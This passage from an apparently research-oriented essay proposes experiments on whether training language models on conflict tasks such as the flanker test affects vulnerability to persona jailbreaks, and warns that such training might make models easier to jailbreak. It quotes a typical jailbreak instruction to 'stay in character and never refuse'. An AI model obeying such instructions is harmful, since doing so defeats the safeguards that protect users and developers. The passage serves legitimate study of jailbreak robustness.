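One group of copies might train on ending famous sayings with unexpected words, or on naming a colour label next to a conflicting word. A control group would get the same amount of training on similar material without the conflict. Each group would need several copies trained on the examples in different orders, because order alone accounted for the remaining 19% of the variation in Chang and colleagues' jailbreak results.

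The researchers should then test both groups on a conflict task that neither has practised, such as the flanker test. If the first group improves only on the tasks it practised, it has learned those tasks and not a general ability to handle conflict, so its jailbreak results would be little evidence for or against the theory. If it improves on new conflict tasks but is just as easy to jailbreak as before, that would be strong evidence against a shared ability. The theory would be supported if persona jailbreaks succeeded less often in the first group but not in the control group, without an increase in refusals of harmless requests.

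An easier first version could use prompts instead of training. Ye's instruction to switch tools after a failure greatly improved two agents' shifting scores, and researchers could check whether it also helps the same agents return to their original goal after pursuing an interim one. Success would be weaker evidence than an effect of training, though, because the prompt might work just by explaining what to do.

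Training on conflict tasks could also make a model less safe. These tasks reward a model for following an explicit instruction against its habits, and many jailbreaks contain such an instruction, for example to stay in character and never refuse. If safety training has made refusal a habit, a model that is better at overriding habits may be easier to jailbreak. To reduce this risk, developers could put the correct instruction in the system prompt and the distracting one in the user's message, so the model practises following the developer's rule when a user pushes against it.
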